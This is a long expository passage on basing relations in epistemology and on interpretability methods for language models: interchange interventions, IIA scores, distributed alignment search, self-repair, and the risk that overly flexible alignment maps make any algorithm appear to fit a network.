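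Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre, where either the four corner legs together or the central leg alone would hold the table up. Likewise, a person can have two reasons that are each enough to produce the same belief. If neither causes the belief in a deviant way, the belief is based on both.

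Unlike the table, the case-file model might use only one route at a time and keep the other in reserve. It could ignore the records whenever there is footage, or ignore the footage whenever both records show an entry. Removing evidence from the file doesn't distinguish either of these models from one that uses both routes at once, because a model that loses the route it was using switches to the other.

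Lehrer's example of the superstitious lawyer raises the question of whether a reserve can be part of a belief's basis. The lawyer believes the client is innocent because of the cards. The lawyer also has a sound argument for the client's innocence, but a strong desire to believe that the murderer has been found keeps it from having any effect. Marshall Swain tried to explain, without giving up the causal view, how the lawyer's belief could still be based on the argument. He called a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant if it doesn't cause the belief but would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the reason and the belief had both still been present.

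The lawyer's argument meets this definition. Suppose the lawyer had believed in the client's innocence without any sign from the cards. The desire would then have to be absent, since it would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, nothing would stop the argument from producing the belief.

Joseph Tolliver objected that Swain's theory can also get the direction of reasoning wrong. A student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. She also knows how to calculate length from period. Without the measurement, her belief about the period would have produced her belief about the length, so Swain's theory implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period. In fact, she inferred the period from the length. A defender of Swain could exclude this case by not allowing extra inferences in the imagined situation.

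An experimenter who intervenes will tend to side with Goldman, who denied that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If the experimenter removes the cards and changes nothing else, the desire remains and the belief disappears. Swain gets a different result because he holds the belief fixed and drops the desire.

Goldman's verdict is also better for judging a model. Suppose a model answers by counting pages but would use the records if someone disabled the page counter. On Swain's theory, its answers might then count as based on the records. This unused route is relevant to how the model would behave after a repair, but it played no part in producing the answers the model has given.

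### Later layers that compensate

Language models can have reserves of this kind. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the later layers read. If an experimenter removes a part that raises the score for yes, a later part may respond to the change and raise the score instead. Researchers call this self-repair.

Self-repair makes a working part look unimportant. Suppose one part adds 4 to the score for "yes", and a later part normally adds nothing but adds 3 when the first is removed. Removing the first part then lowers the score by only 1. If we remove the first part but hold the later one at its original value, the score falls by the full 4.

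Deleting a part's activations can trigger a backup that hides what the part does, which is another reason to replace them instead. Chan and colleagues describe an imaginary model that normally uses two modules. Its training randomly switched modules off, so it learned to use a third when the second outputs zero. Setting the second module to zero makes the third take over, so the second appears to do nothing. If the experimenter instead replaces the second module's activations with ones from another input, the third doesn't take over, and the model does noticeably worse.

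Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how many connections a language model can do without when it continues a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should output D. They studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. An automated search removed the connections that mattered least and kept a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task. The researchers used common and rare tokens and repeated each search three times, which gave them 75 circuits.

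The circuits differed considerably, even between searches on tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues explain that a model can often work without a particular connection because the computation can take redundant or compensating routes. They also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their method detected the difference, which shows that it can detect separate mechanisms.

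These results show that finding a circuit that can produce the answer is not enough to identify the one that did. A search might keep one of two duplicate routes and discard the other, even though the model uses both. The results concern redundancy in general, and don't show how strongly later layers respond when an earlier part fails.

Makou and colleagues also found that circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate when a test kept every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, as many tests do, than when it kept only the connections the search had selected. Keeping whole parts can leave other routes to the answer open, so a test for those routes should cut individual connections.

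### Testing one route while the others stay fixed

To find out which route produced a yes when all the evidence agrees, the researcher can change what one route delivers and prevent the others from reacting. To test the camera's route:

1. Run the model on the file with all three pieces of evidence, and store its activations.
2. Run it on the same file without the footage, and store those activations too.
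3. Recompute the answer from the first run, but with the camera's signal to the output taken from the second. Keep everything else at its value from the first run, including any part that would have responded to the missing footage.

The same procedure works for the records. The table shows how the results differ from simply removing evidence.

| Change to the file or the model | Uses both routes | Ignores the records if there is footage | Ignores the footage if both records show an entry |
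|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the log from the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the footage from the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block only the camera's route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Block only the records' route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block both routes | No | No | No |

The first model's answer depends on all the evidence, the second's on the footage, and the third's on the two records. The last row also lets the researcher check the method, because if the answer is still yes with both routes blocked, there is a third route that the researcher hasn't found.

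Chan and colleagues tested routes separately by scrubbing the query, keys and values of the induction heads one at a time. Testing every combination becomes laborious with many routes, since ten routes can be blocked in 1,023 combinations. A researcher can first use scrubbing to check whether anything outside her list of routes matters. If nothing does, she needs to separate only the routes on the list.

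If the model answers no when a route is blocked, that result still needs checking. Holding one route fixed while changing another can give the later layers a combination of activations that no real file produces. The model may then answer no because the combination is unusual, regardless of what its original answer depended on.

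## Reading partial fits and faithfulness scores

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between chance and 100% can come from noise in a network that otherwise follows the proposed algorithm, from a different algorithm that often gives the same answers, or from a network that follows the proposed algorithm only on some inputs. If the cause is noise, most answers may still come from the proposed algorithm, but in the other two cases an answer may rest on something the researcher hasn't considered. All three can produce the same score, so to tell them apart she has to look at which swaps failed.

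### A camera report that passes for the whole answer

Li and colleagues found such a score in GPT-2-small, which they had trained on the puzzle with the same structure as the building example. They deliberately started with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, o5, and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for sites that carried it. One site, at text position 77 in layer 7, had an IIA of about 0.78.

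We would expect roughly this score from a site that carries only o3, the camera report. Suppose the log, the badge record and the camera each independently show the suspect inside in half of the files, so that both records show an entry in a quarter of them. Copying the site replaces only the base's camera report with the source's, so the model answers yes if both of the base's records show an entry or the source's camera shows the suspect inside. The hypothesis predicts the source's own answer, which is yes if both of the source's records show an entry or its camera shows the suspect inside.

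If o4 ("both records show an entry") has the same value in the two files, the model's answer always matches the prediction. This happens in 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16 of pairs. In the other 6/16, the two match only if the source has footage, which is half the time:

expected IIA = 10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 0.8125

The remaining gap of about three points could come from an imperfect rotation or from the particular inputs sampled. The site's position also supports this reading. Judging by the prompt layout, position 77 comes after the two symbols that decide o3 but before the last two symbols, which o1 and o2 depend on. The site therefore couldn't have carried the whole answer, even though nearly four in five swaps succeeded.

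In the building example, a site with no effect scores 0.8125 when tested for o4 but only 34 out of 64, or 53%, when tested for o5. A score of 0.8125 is therefore exactly at the baseline for o4 but well above it for o5, so a researcher should report the baseline for her own variable and files.

### Average error, worst-case error and the choice of swaps

Constructive abstraction either holds exactly or fails, because it requires the two sides of the equation for an exact fit to be equal. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead measures the distance between them. Its strictest measure takes the largest distance over all inputs and all allowed interventions. A less strict one averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Another uses the probability of an error above a chosen size, which suits someone who can tolerate small errors but not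 serious ones.

IIA averages over both inputs and interventions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat it as a special case of a general method with three parts: a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities, which for IIA is the mean.

One of their examples shows that an average error can hide how the errors are distributed. A detailed model adds two whole numbers, while a simpler model works only with multiples of ten. If we round the detailed model's numbers down to multiples of ten for the comparison, the average error is 4.5. The simpler model is exactly right for 55% of pairs and wrong by 10 for the other 45%, where the last digits add up to ten or more.

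The worst-case score has the opposite fault when each swap can only succeed or fail, because one failure in a million swaps gives the same score as a million failures. It is still useful when testing for deviant reasoning, since a network might reason that way only rarely.

The choice of interventions also affects the score. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Heating one corner enormously and freezing the rest could produce the right average, but nobody means that by setting the temperature, and a heater with a fan won't do it. They therefore weight each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to carry out the simple one that way. In an interchange test, the collection of files sets these weights, because it determines which activations get copied and how often.

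This makes it easy to raise a score without learning anything new about the network. If a share q of the files has both records and half have footage, the camera site's expected score as a carrier of the whole answer is 1 − q(1 − q). When q is a quarter, the score is 0.8125. When only 1% of files have both records, it is 0.99, although the site still doesn't respond to the records at all. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), earlier work usually fixed the environment and took either the average or the worst error over interventions. The paper's own measure also covers a range of environments. For the case-file model, this could mean separately scoring collections where few or many files have both records, then reporting the lowest score.

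### How precise a score is

Even for a fixed collection of files, a score from a limited number of swaps is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides bounds for it. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the score is meant to cover, and then draws both at random. If she decides on n swaps in advance, the true score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

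of her estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. She would need about 1,750 swaps for a margin as small as the gap between 0.78 and 0.8125.

This formula assumes independent draws. A sample of 512 inputs gives more than 130,000 pairs to test, but each input appears in 511 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

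The formula also fails if she keeps checking the score and stops when she likes it. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of ranges that, with the stated probability, all contain the true score, however often she checks. The simplest kind has a wide margin, 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A better kind works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. If a value is correct, the chance that the bets against it ever multiply the starting money by 20 is at most 5%, so she can reject any value for which they do. This narrows the range much faster when the results vary little.

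Asiaee tested these methods on compressed versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one version, a layer kept the 256 of its 512 units whose activations varied most. The test swapped each of these units with a fixed probability and compared the answers of the compressed and original networks. At a swap probability of 50%, they agreed 69% of the time. At 10%, they agreed 99% of the time. In that case, the betting method needed 64 samples to establish that the true rate of agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. Both scores are accurate for the same compressed network, and they differ because swapping more units made the test more severe.

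A researcher looking for deviance will want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee's method allows this if the researcher still draws some swaps from the original distribution and gives less weight to the kinds she has oversampled. Sampling this way was better at finding failures than at confirming high scores. In the example above, it roughly doubled the number of samples needed, from 64 to 131.

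Asiaee's earlier *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a bound that helps identify one source of noise. If a network's score for yes exceeds its score for no by more than 2ε after a swap, and the simplified model's scores differ from the network's by at most ε, both must answer yes. Their rate of disagreement is therefore at most the rate of margins of 2ε or less plus the rate of score differences above ε. A failure may be noise of this kind only if the network's scores for yes and no were close on that file.

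None of these bounds can show that the hypothesis is true. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from finding out whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure, and offers a solution only to the first. If 1% of the files have both records, running more swaps will make us more confident that the camera site scores 99% as a carrier of the whole answer.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

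Li and colleagues developed a way to find out where a hypothesis fails. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and use the results to sort the inputs into groups.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input.

The third step uses an interchangeability graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. The hypothesis fits perfectly on any set of inputs in which every pair is joined. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so the search accepts sets in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, adds others one at a time, and keeps the largest set.

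The fourth step guards against cherry-picking, because anyone who chooses which inputs to count after seeing the results can find a set that makes the fit look better than it is. If a classifier can predict which new inputs belong to the set, the set probably reflects a real difference in how the model handles them.

In the logic task, the site at position 77 divided the inputs into those with o4 false and those with o4 true, as the calculation above predicts. The expected fit is perfect within each group, while half of the swaps across groups should succeed. Only a quarter of the pairs across groups should be joined, because swaps succeed in both directions only if both files have footage. Li and colleagues concluded that they needed to split their single variable o5 into o4 and o3.

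They then repeated the procedure for o4. DAS found a nearly perfect site at position 81 and a partial one at position 78, where the groups differed in o1. This gave them the whole algorithm, although they had started with only its output. This second partial fit would have been easy to dismiss because, on the same assumptions as before, a site carrying only the log should score 87.5% as a carrier of o4, just six points more than a site that does nothing.

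At position 77, the group with o4 false provides better evidence than the group with o4 true. When o4 is false, half of the swaps should change the answer, and their success shows that the site carries the camera report. When o4 is true, the correct answer is always yes, so any site would pass, including an idle one. Before relying on a group's high score, a researcher should check how many of its swaps should have changed the answer.

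Li and colleagues' entity-binding test, which examined whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds a statement by its position in a list, is more informative in this respect. Only 24% of pairs were joined, and the graph separated the positions where the hypothesis works (the first three and the last) from the rest without anyone inspecting them. A classifier given only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as long lists of numbers, most of them zero. It selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, which suggests that position alone doesn't explain when the model uses this mechanism.

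Their factual recall test used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a benchmark of facts about cities. They trained a version of DAS to find directions that carry a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. On new pairs, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined. However, the IIA was around 98% for each of two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities.

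Li and colleagues take this to mean that the directions distinguish a few major languages without representing language in general, but the evidence may not support even that. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so directions with no effect would also produce groups of cities that share a language. The high scores within these groups are therefore weak evidence that the directions encode any information about language.

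### Several algorithms in one network

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They tested hypotheses that each had a single intermediate variable, which was either one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

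In the first four layers, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In the layers between, the hypotheses about single numbers and about sums of two numbers each fitted partially. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two sums, probably because GPT-2 has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third. The network seemed to pass gradually from one state to the next, and to be in different states for different inputs at the same layer.

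The hypothesis that used only the total fitted perfectly in every layer, even those where the network had apparently not added anything yet. It has no step between the numbers and the answer, so it predicts only that copying enough of the activations also copies the answer, which would be true of almost any way of adding.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, describe the same problem with a model of lung cancer. Simplifying the model to the effect of smoking on a health index gave an error of 0.385, while simplifying it to a single variable gave an error of zero because there was no causal relation left to get wrong. Anyone choosing between the two by error alone would pick the one with no causal information.

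Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both the faithfulness of a hypothesis, which is its IIA, and its strength, which is the share of inputs for which it includes an intermediate step. They also let one hypothesis combine several algorithms. For example, a network might start by adding the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, start by adding the last two if the first is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once. They assign inputs that don't fit any of the proposed steps to the trivial hypothesis.

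To assign inputs to hypotheses, the method runs interchange interventions on every pair of inputs, in both directions, under each hypothesis. A pair scores 1 if both directions succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. For each hypothesis, the method then adds inputs, starting with the best connected, as long as the average score stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. A higher level leaves more inputs unexplained.

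The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2-small evaluated 64 short logical expressions. When the required faithfulness was 100%, no single algorithm in the comparison covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not be used to distinguish hypotheses that propose quite different steps.

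A combined hypothesis describes what an earlier section called a partial route. Using different orders of addition for different inputs is harmless, since each order is a sound way to reach the total. The inputs left to the trivial hypothesis are more worrying, because on those the network could be reasoning in a sound way that nobody has proposed or using a feature unrelated to the evidence.

### From the average to one answer

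Basing relates particular evidence to a particular answer, such as the model's yes to a file with both records and no footage. IIA compares the network and the algorithm one swap at a time, so the information about this answer is lost only when the researcher averages the results. Some other measures lose it earlier. Zennaro and colleagues compare probability distributions, and they point out that two models can have the same distributions and still treat an individual differently.

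To study one answer, the researcher can use its file as the base for every swap and vary only the source. In a grid of all the swaps, with a row for each base and a column for each source, these are the swaps in that file's row.

Suppose one model uses the site that carries o4 for 95% of files. For the other 5%, the site still holds the right value, but the model gets its answer by counting pages elsewhere. A second model does the reverse, using o4 for 5% of files and counting pages for the rest. The file in question belongs to the 5% in both cases. With the same mix of evidence as before, the expected scores are:

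| Model | Average over all swaps | Row for the file with both records and no footage |
|---|---|---|
| Uses o4 for most files, but not for this one | 99.1% | 25% |
| Counts pages for most files, but uses o4 for this one | 82.2% | 100% |

If the researcher trusted any average above 90%, she would accept the first model's answer, which is based on the number of pages, and reject the second model's, which is based on the records. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the average covers a collection of files, and any value below 100% allows for some answers based on something other than the records.

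A model with a higher average score doesn't necessarily reason better. In the building example, a site that carries "the log or the camera shows an entry" scores 69% when tested for o4, while an idle site scores 81%. Yet the first site could belong to a model that reasons soundly using a different algorithm.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also examine one input at a time. If the true algorithm is among their candidates, the candidates not ruled out correctly predict the result of every edit to that image up to a set size. An average score would allow exceptions. In a version with continuous ink colours, reaching this guarantee took an average of 13.6 edits per image. When the network bypassed a step that all the candidates included, 20 random checks detected 69% of the false guarantees.

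A row's score depends on which sources are used. If the copied activations actually hold the number of pages in the source file, and no source has footage, the row for the file with both records will be perfect, because every source with two pages also has two records. Including sources with footage lowers the score to 62.5%. If the base itself has footage, no swap of o4 should change the answer, so even an idle site gets a perfect row. For such a file, the researcher has to block the separate routes, as she would for any answer with more than one sufficient reason.

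Failures in a row can also come from the sources. If a source doesn't carry o4 properly at the site, swaps from it will tend to fail in other rows too, which the researcher can check by reading down its column.

The row shows how the answer depends on the step, but each swap overwrites the value that the file's own evidence produced. To find out what that value was, she can use the file as a source and read its column. If the site holds "both records show an entry", copying that value into a file with no evidence should change the answer to yes. She also needs to remove the log and the badge record separately and check that the value changes, because otherwise the value might come from something else in the file.

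If the row, the column and these further swaps all come out as predicted, the researcher has good evidence that McCain's conditions hold for this answer, at least relative to the variables in her algorithm. Turri's account also requires that the answer come from a habit of treating records as evidence, and to test for a habit she has to return to many files. But she can now look for files whose rows and columns show the same pattern, and find out what the exceptions have in common.

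## Limiting how flexible the alignment may be

Every score for a distributed variable depends on an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations in new coordinates, some of which the researcher then pairs with the variable. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and more flexible maps could be useful because a network may store a step of its reasoning in a form that no rotation can isolate. But if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that does the task, so a deviant algorithm can score as well as the proper one.

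### Rocks that run programs

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, trace this problem to arguments that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle published in 1988 and 1992 respectively. The arguments concern the view that a physical system runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that each physical change matches a step. A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through a series of states. If we may label them as we like, we can call one "read the log", the next "read the badge record" and the next "answer yes", and on this view the rock has followed the procedure.

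David Chalmers answered in 1996 that each component of the program's state must map to its own part of the system, and that changing that part must have the effects the program specifies. The rock fails this test because nothing we do to its "badge record" would change its "answer" in the right way.

Interchange interventions test for this kind of causal match. Geiger and colleagues point out that a recent theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than the old objection, because it applies to causal accounts as well.

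### A map that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold and the researcher may use any invertible map in each layer. The assumptions are:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
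2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one pattern of activations that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in layers that follow the order of the steps, and every layer has a unit to spare.
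5. The network does the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, since some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

The case-file model shows how the proof works. No two files produce the same activations, so each pattern of activations identifies its file. Because there are far more real numbers than files, the map can give each file a different number in every new coordinate. The coordinate paired with o4 ("both records show an entry") then identifies the whole file alone, and so does the spare coordinate.

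Suppose we copy the o4 coordinate from file 12, which has both records, into a run on file 7, which is empty. The o4 coordinate now identifies file 12 and the spare one identifies file 7. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any pattern of activations that isn't already in use. The algorithm would answer yes for file 7 with o4 taken from file 12, so in the proof the map uses a pattern that makes the network answer yes. The map treats every other pair of files the same way, and there are always enough unused patterns to do this.

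The map therefore works like a table of the algorithm's answers after every possible swap. The network only has to turn the chosen pattern into a yes or a no.

Unrestricted maps undermine the comparison between the intended algorithm and the page counter. If we copy activations from a file with only footage into a file with only the badge record, the intended algorithm predicts no and the page counter predicts yes. The researcher can fit both algorithms to the same network by using one map that produces a no for this pair and another that produces a yes, so both algorithms score 100%.

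The theorem does require the algorithm and the network to agree on unaltered files, so the model correctly answering no to two pages of irrelevant text still counts as evidence against the page counter. But the researcher needed swaps to distinguish algorithms that agree on all her ordinary files, and swaps can't do this when the map is unrestricted.

### Untrained networks that pass

A proof that an alignment map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used reversible networks as the maps. These are invertible neural networks, and adding layers or units makes them more flexible.

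They first examined a network with three layers of 16 units that had learned the pairs task. With linear maps, the three-step procedure fitted the third layer much worse than the first two, but with non-linear maps it fitted all three almost perfectly. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

In the other main experiment, the models had to predict a name. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all four models perfectly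 while their weights were still random.

The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes the network does the task. Since the models couldn't do it, the maps must have learned to do the task. The test sentences were new, so memorizing whole sentences can't explain the scores.

The researchers tried maps of different complexity on the largest model throughout its training. The model started to do the task after about 3,000 steps, and simpler maps came to fit as training went on.

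| Alignment map | Fit with the 410-million-weight model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | High from the start, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The linear score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as we would hope from a method that detects the model's reasoning. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

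### What the flexible maps could not learn

DAS couldn't fit the rival algorithm for the pairs task that stores the identity of the first object, and non-linear maps couldn't either. Its IIA stayed at around 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps got above 99% on those same swaps, but with 1,280,000 training swaps it never got above 55% on them. The map could apparently memorize the answers for the small set but not for the large one.

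The network still encoded the object's identity. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs ten times and never found two with the same activations. But training had pushed the activations for some inputs very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs with different results was about 45 times the smallest distance between inputs with the same results for both comparisons. Before the first layer, the ratio was only about two.

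So a flexible map has trouble recovering details that the network has learned to discard. This helps rule out some rivals, but probably not the page counter, since a model could easily keep its representations of long and short files far apart for reasons unrelated to the suspect.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even a complex map couldn't make the algorithm fit the largest model with random weights. The algorithm still fitted the trained model perfectly with a complex map and reasonably well with a linear one.

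### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three comparisons, A, B and C, each true if two objects match. One algorithm computes "(A and B) or (B and C)" and the other computes "B and (A or C)". The two algorithms always give the same answer, as do the intended algorithm in the building example and its sound alternative. The researchers trained two networks, each to use a different one of these algorithms in its second layer, then searched that layer in each network for both algorithms.

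| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for "(A and B) or (B and C)" | IIA for "B and (A or C)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(A and B) or (B and C)" | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| "B and (A or C)" | Linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps made both algorithms fit.

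The restriction also deals with the circuit that compares the first pair but never uses the result. That circuit seemed to follow the three-step procedure only after a change of variables, and no linear change of variables would have worked. To see why, suppose that the circuit answers yes when the variable holding its whole answer is above some threshold t. After a linear change of coordinates, that variable is the sum of a contribution u from the coordinates for the first comparison and a contribution v from those for the second. The procedure says yes if both pairs match or both differ, so it requires

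u(match) + v(match) > t and u(differ) + v(differ) > t

u(match) + v(differ) < t and u(differ) + v(match) < t

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the four contributions sum to more than 2t. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is less than 2t, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

This probably also explains the low linear scores in the third layer of the pairs network. As Sutter and colleagues define that network, it computes its answer from weighted sums of the third layer's activations, so no linear map could find two separate comparisons there that control the answer as they do in the procedure. The comparisons must already have been combined by that layer, which could not be seen from the non-linear map's nearly perfect score.

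The architecture of neural networks also gives a reason to expect linear maps to work. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the list as a magnitude. So if a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, and no rotation could separate them.

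A linear search could therefore miss a sound step in the reasoning. Failing to find o4 in the case-file model doesn't show that the model counts pages. A successful linear search is better evidence, although some misleading swaps are still possible under the restriction because they work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

### Charging for complexity

Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute the variable even if the network never does. Some proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorize. Others proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the variable can be, given the activations. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

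The same difficulty applies to alignment maps, because nobody knows how much an extra layer should have to improve accuracy to justify the added flexibility. A linear map with an IIA of 90% might be better or worse evidence than a two-layer map with an IIA of 100%.

Someone looking for deviance can avoid part of this problem by comparing algorithms instead of judging one alone. She can try the same kind of map on both the intended algorithm and the page counter, starting with the simplest kind, and see which algorithm fits first. This would have worked on the networks with a known algorithm, since the linear maps already separated the two candidates.

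But a little extra flexibility can make a large difference. The researchers also trained a network on the same task without imposing an algorithm. In its later layers, linear maps scored close to 50% for "(A and B) or (B and C)", while a one-layer non-linear map with a hidden size of only four fitted almost perfectly. The network may have stored those steps non-linearly, or the map may have computed them. We can't tell which from the score alone. A researcher should therefore choose the kind of map before she sees the results, or report the results for every kind she tried.

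### Random networks and trained page counters

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because their standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports a similar false discovery in a language model. Using the activations of a BERT model with random weights on 300 texts from film reviews, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether a text was positive.

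One suggested control is to run every analysis on a second network with the same architecture but random weights, and to require the trained network to score higher. On the name task, the non-linear maps fail this control when the training and test sentences share names, because both networks get perfect scores. They pass when the names differ.

Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar" and recommend also testing against meaningful alternative computations. It is too low for ruling out deviant reasoning, because a model that had learned to count pages would also differ from a random network. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the case-file model uses the records as evidence.

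A better control would be a network known to be deviant. The researcher could train a copy of the model to answer by counting pages, then search it for o4 with the same kind of map. If o4 fits the copy as well as it fits the original, the map is too flexible for the test to detect this fault. The networks trained to use a known algorithm are already a control of this kind, and linear maps passed it while non-linear maps failed. However, she can build such a control only for a rival she has thought of.

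### Asking the fit to predict new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave restrictions on maps out of the definition of implementation. Such a restriction could require the variables to correspond to natural parts of the network, or it could rely on a separate theory of what the network's activations represent. As with the circuit with the unused comparison, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of what the network does.

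A good explanation usually has to cover more than the behaviour already observed. We also want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and most tasks are too open-ended to specify completely. So Geiger and colleagues also ask that the fit help predict behaviour in new cases. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do this.

Requiring a map to work on new inputs makes sense only if the map was learned from a sample. The map in the proof covers every possible text, so there are no new inputs on which it could fail. For learned maps, the choice of new inputs matters. On the name task, new sentences didn't expose the maps that had solved the task for an untrained model, but new names did. For the case-file model, new suspects and dates might expose a map that had memorized its training files. They wouldn't expose a page counter,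 which works equally well for any suspect. Exposing one would take files whose length doesn't match the evidence.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fit found on familiar inputs helps with unfamiliar ones. They mainly studied Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: predicting a name, checking whether a price is within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. They changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the answers, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars, adding typos or rewording the text. The changes made the model less accurate, with rewording the name task, for example, lowering its accuracy from 98% to 71%. The researchers then tried to predict which of the model's answers were right.

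Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Use DAS on familiar inputs to find the activations paired with an important variable.
2. Run the model on a new input, and copy those activations into its runs on several familiar inputs that it gets right.
3. Measure how strongly the resulting outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions. The stronger the agreement, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is right.

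Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The price task results show why the method is useful.

| Method | Familiar prices | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first output tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe trained on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
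| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prices but was not much better than guessing after the change, presumably because it had relied partly on features that happened to accompany right answers in dollars. Counterfactual simulation uses activations that affect the answer, and its score fell much less. It was the best method on eight of the ten changed versions of the tasks and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar multiple-choice questions, however, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Those questions cover many subjects and share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of the reasoning.

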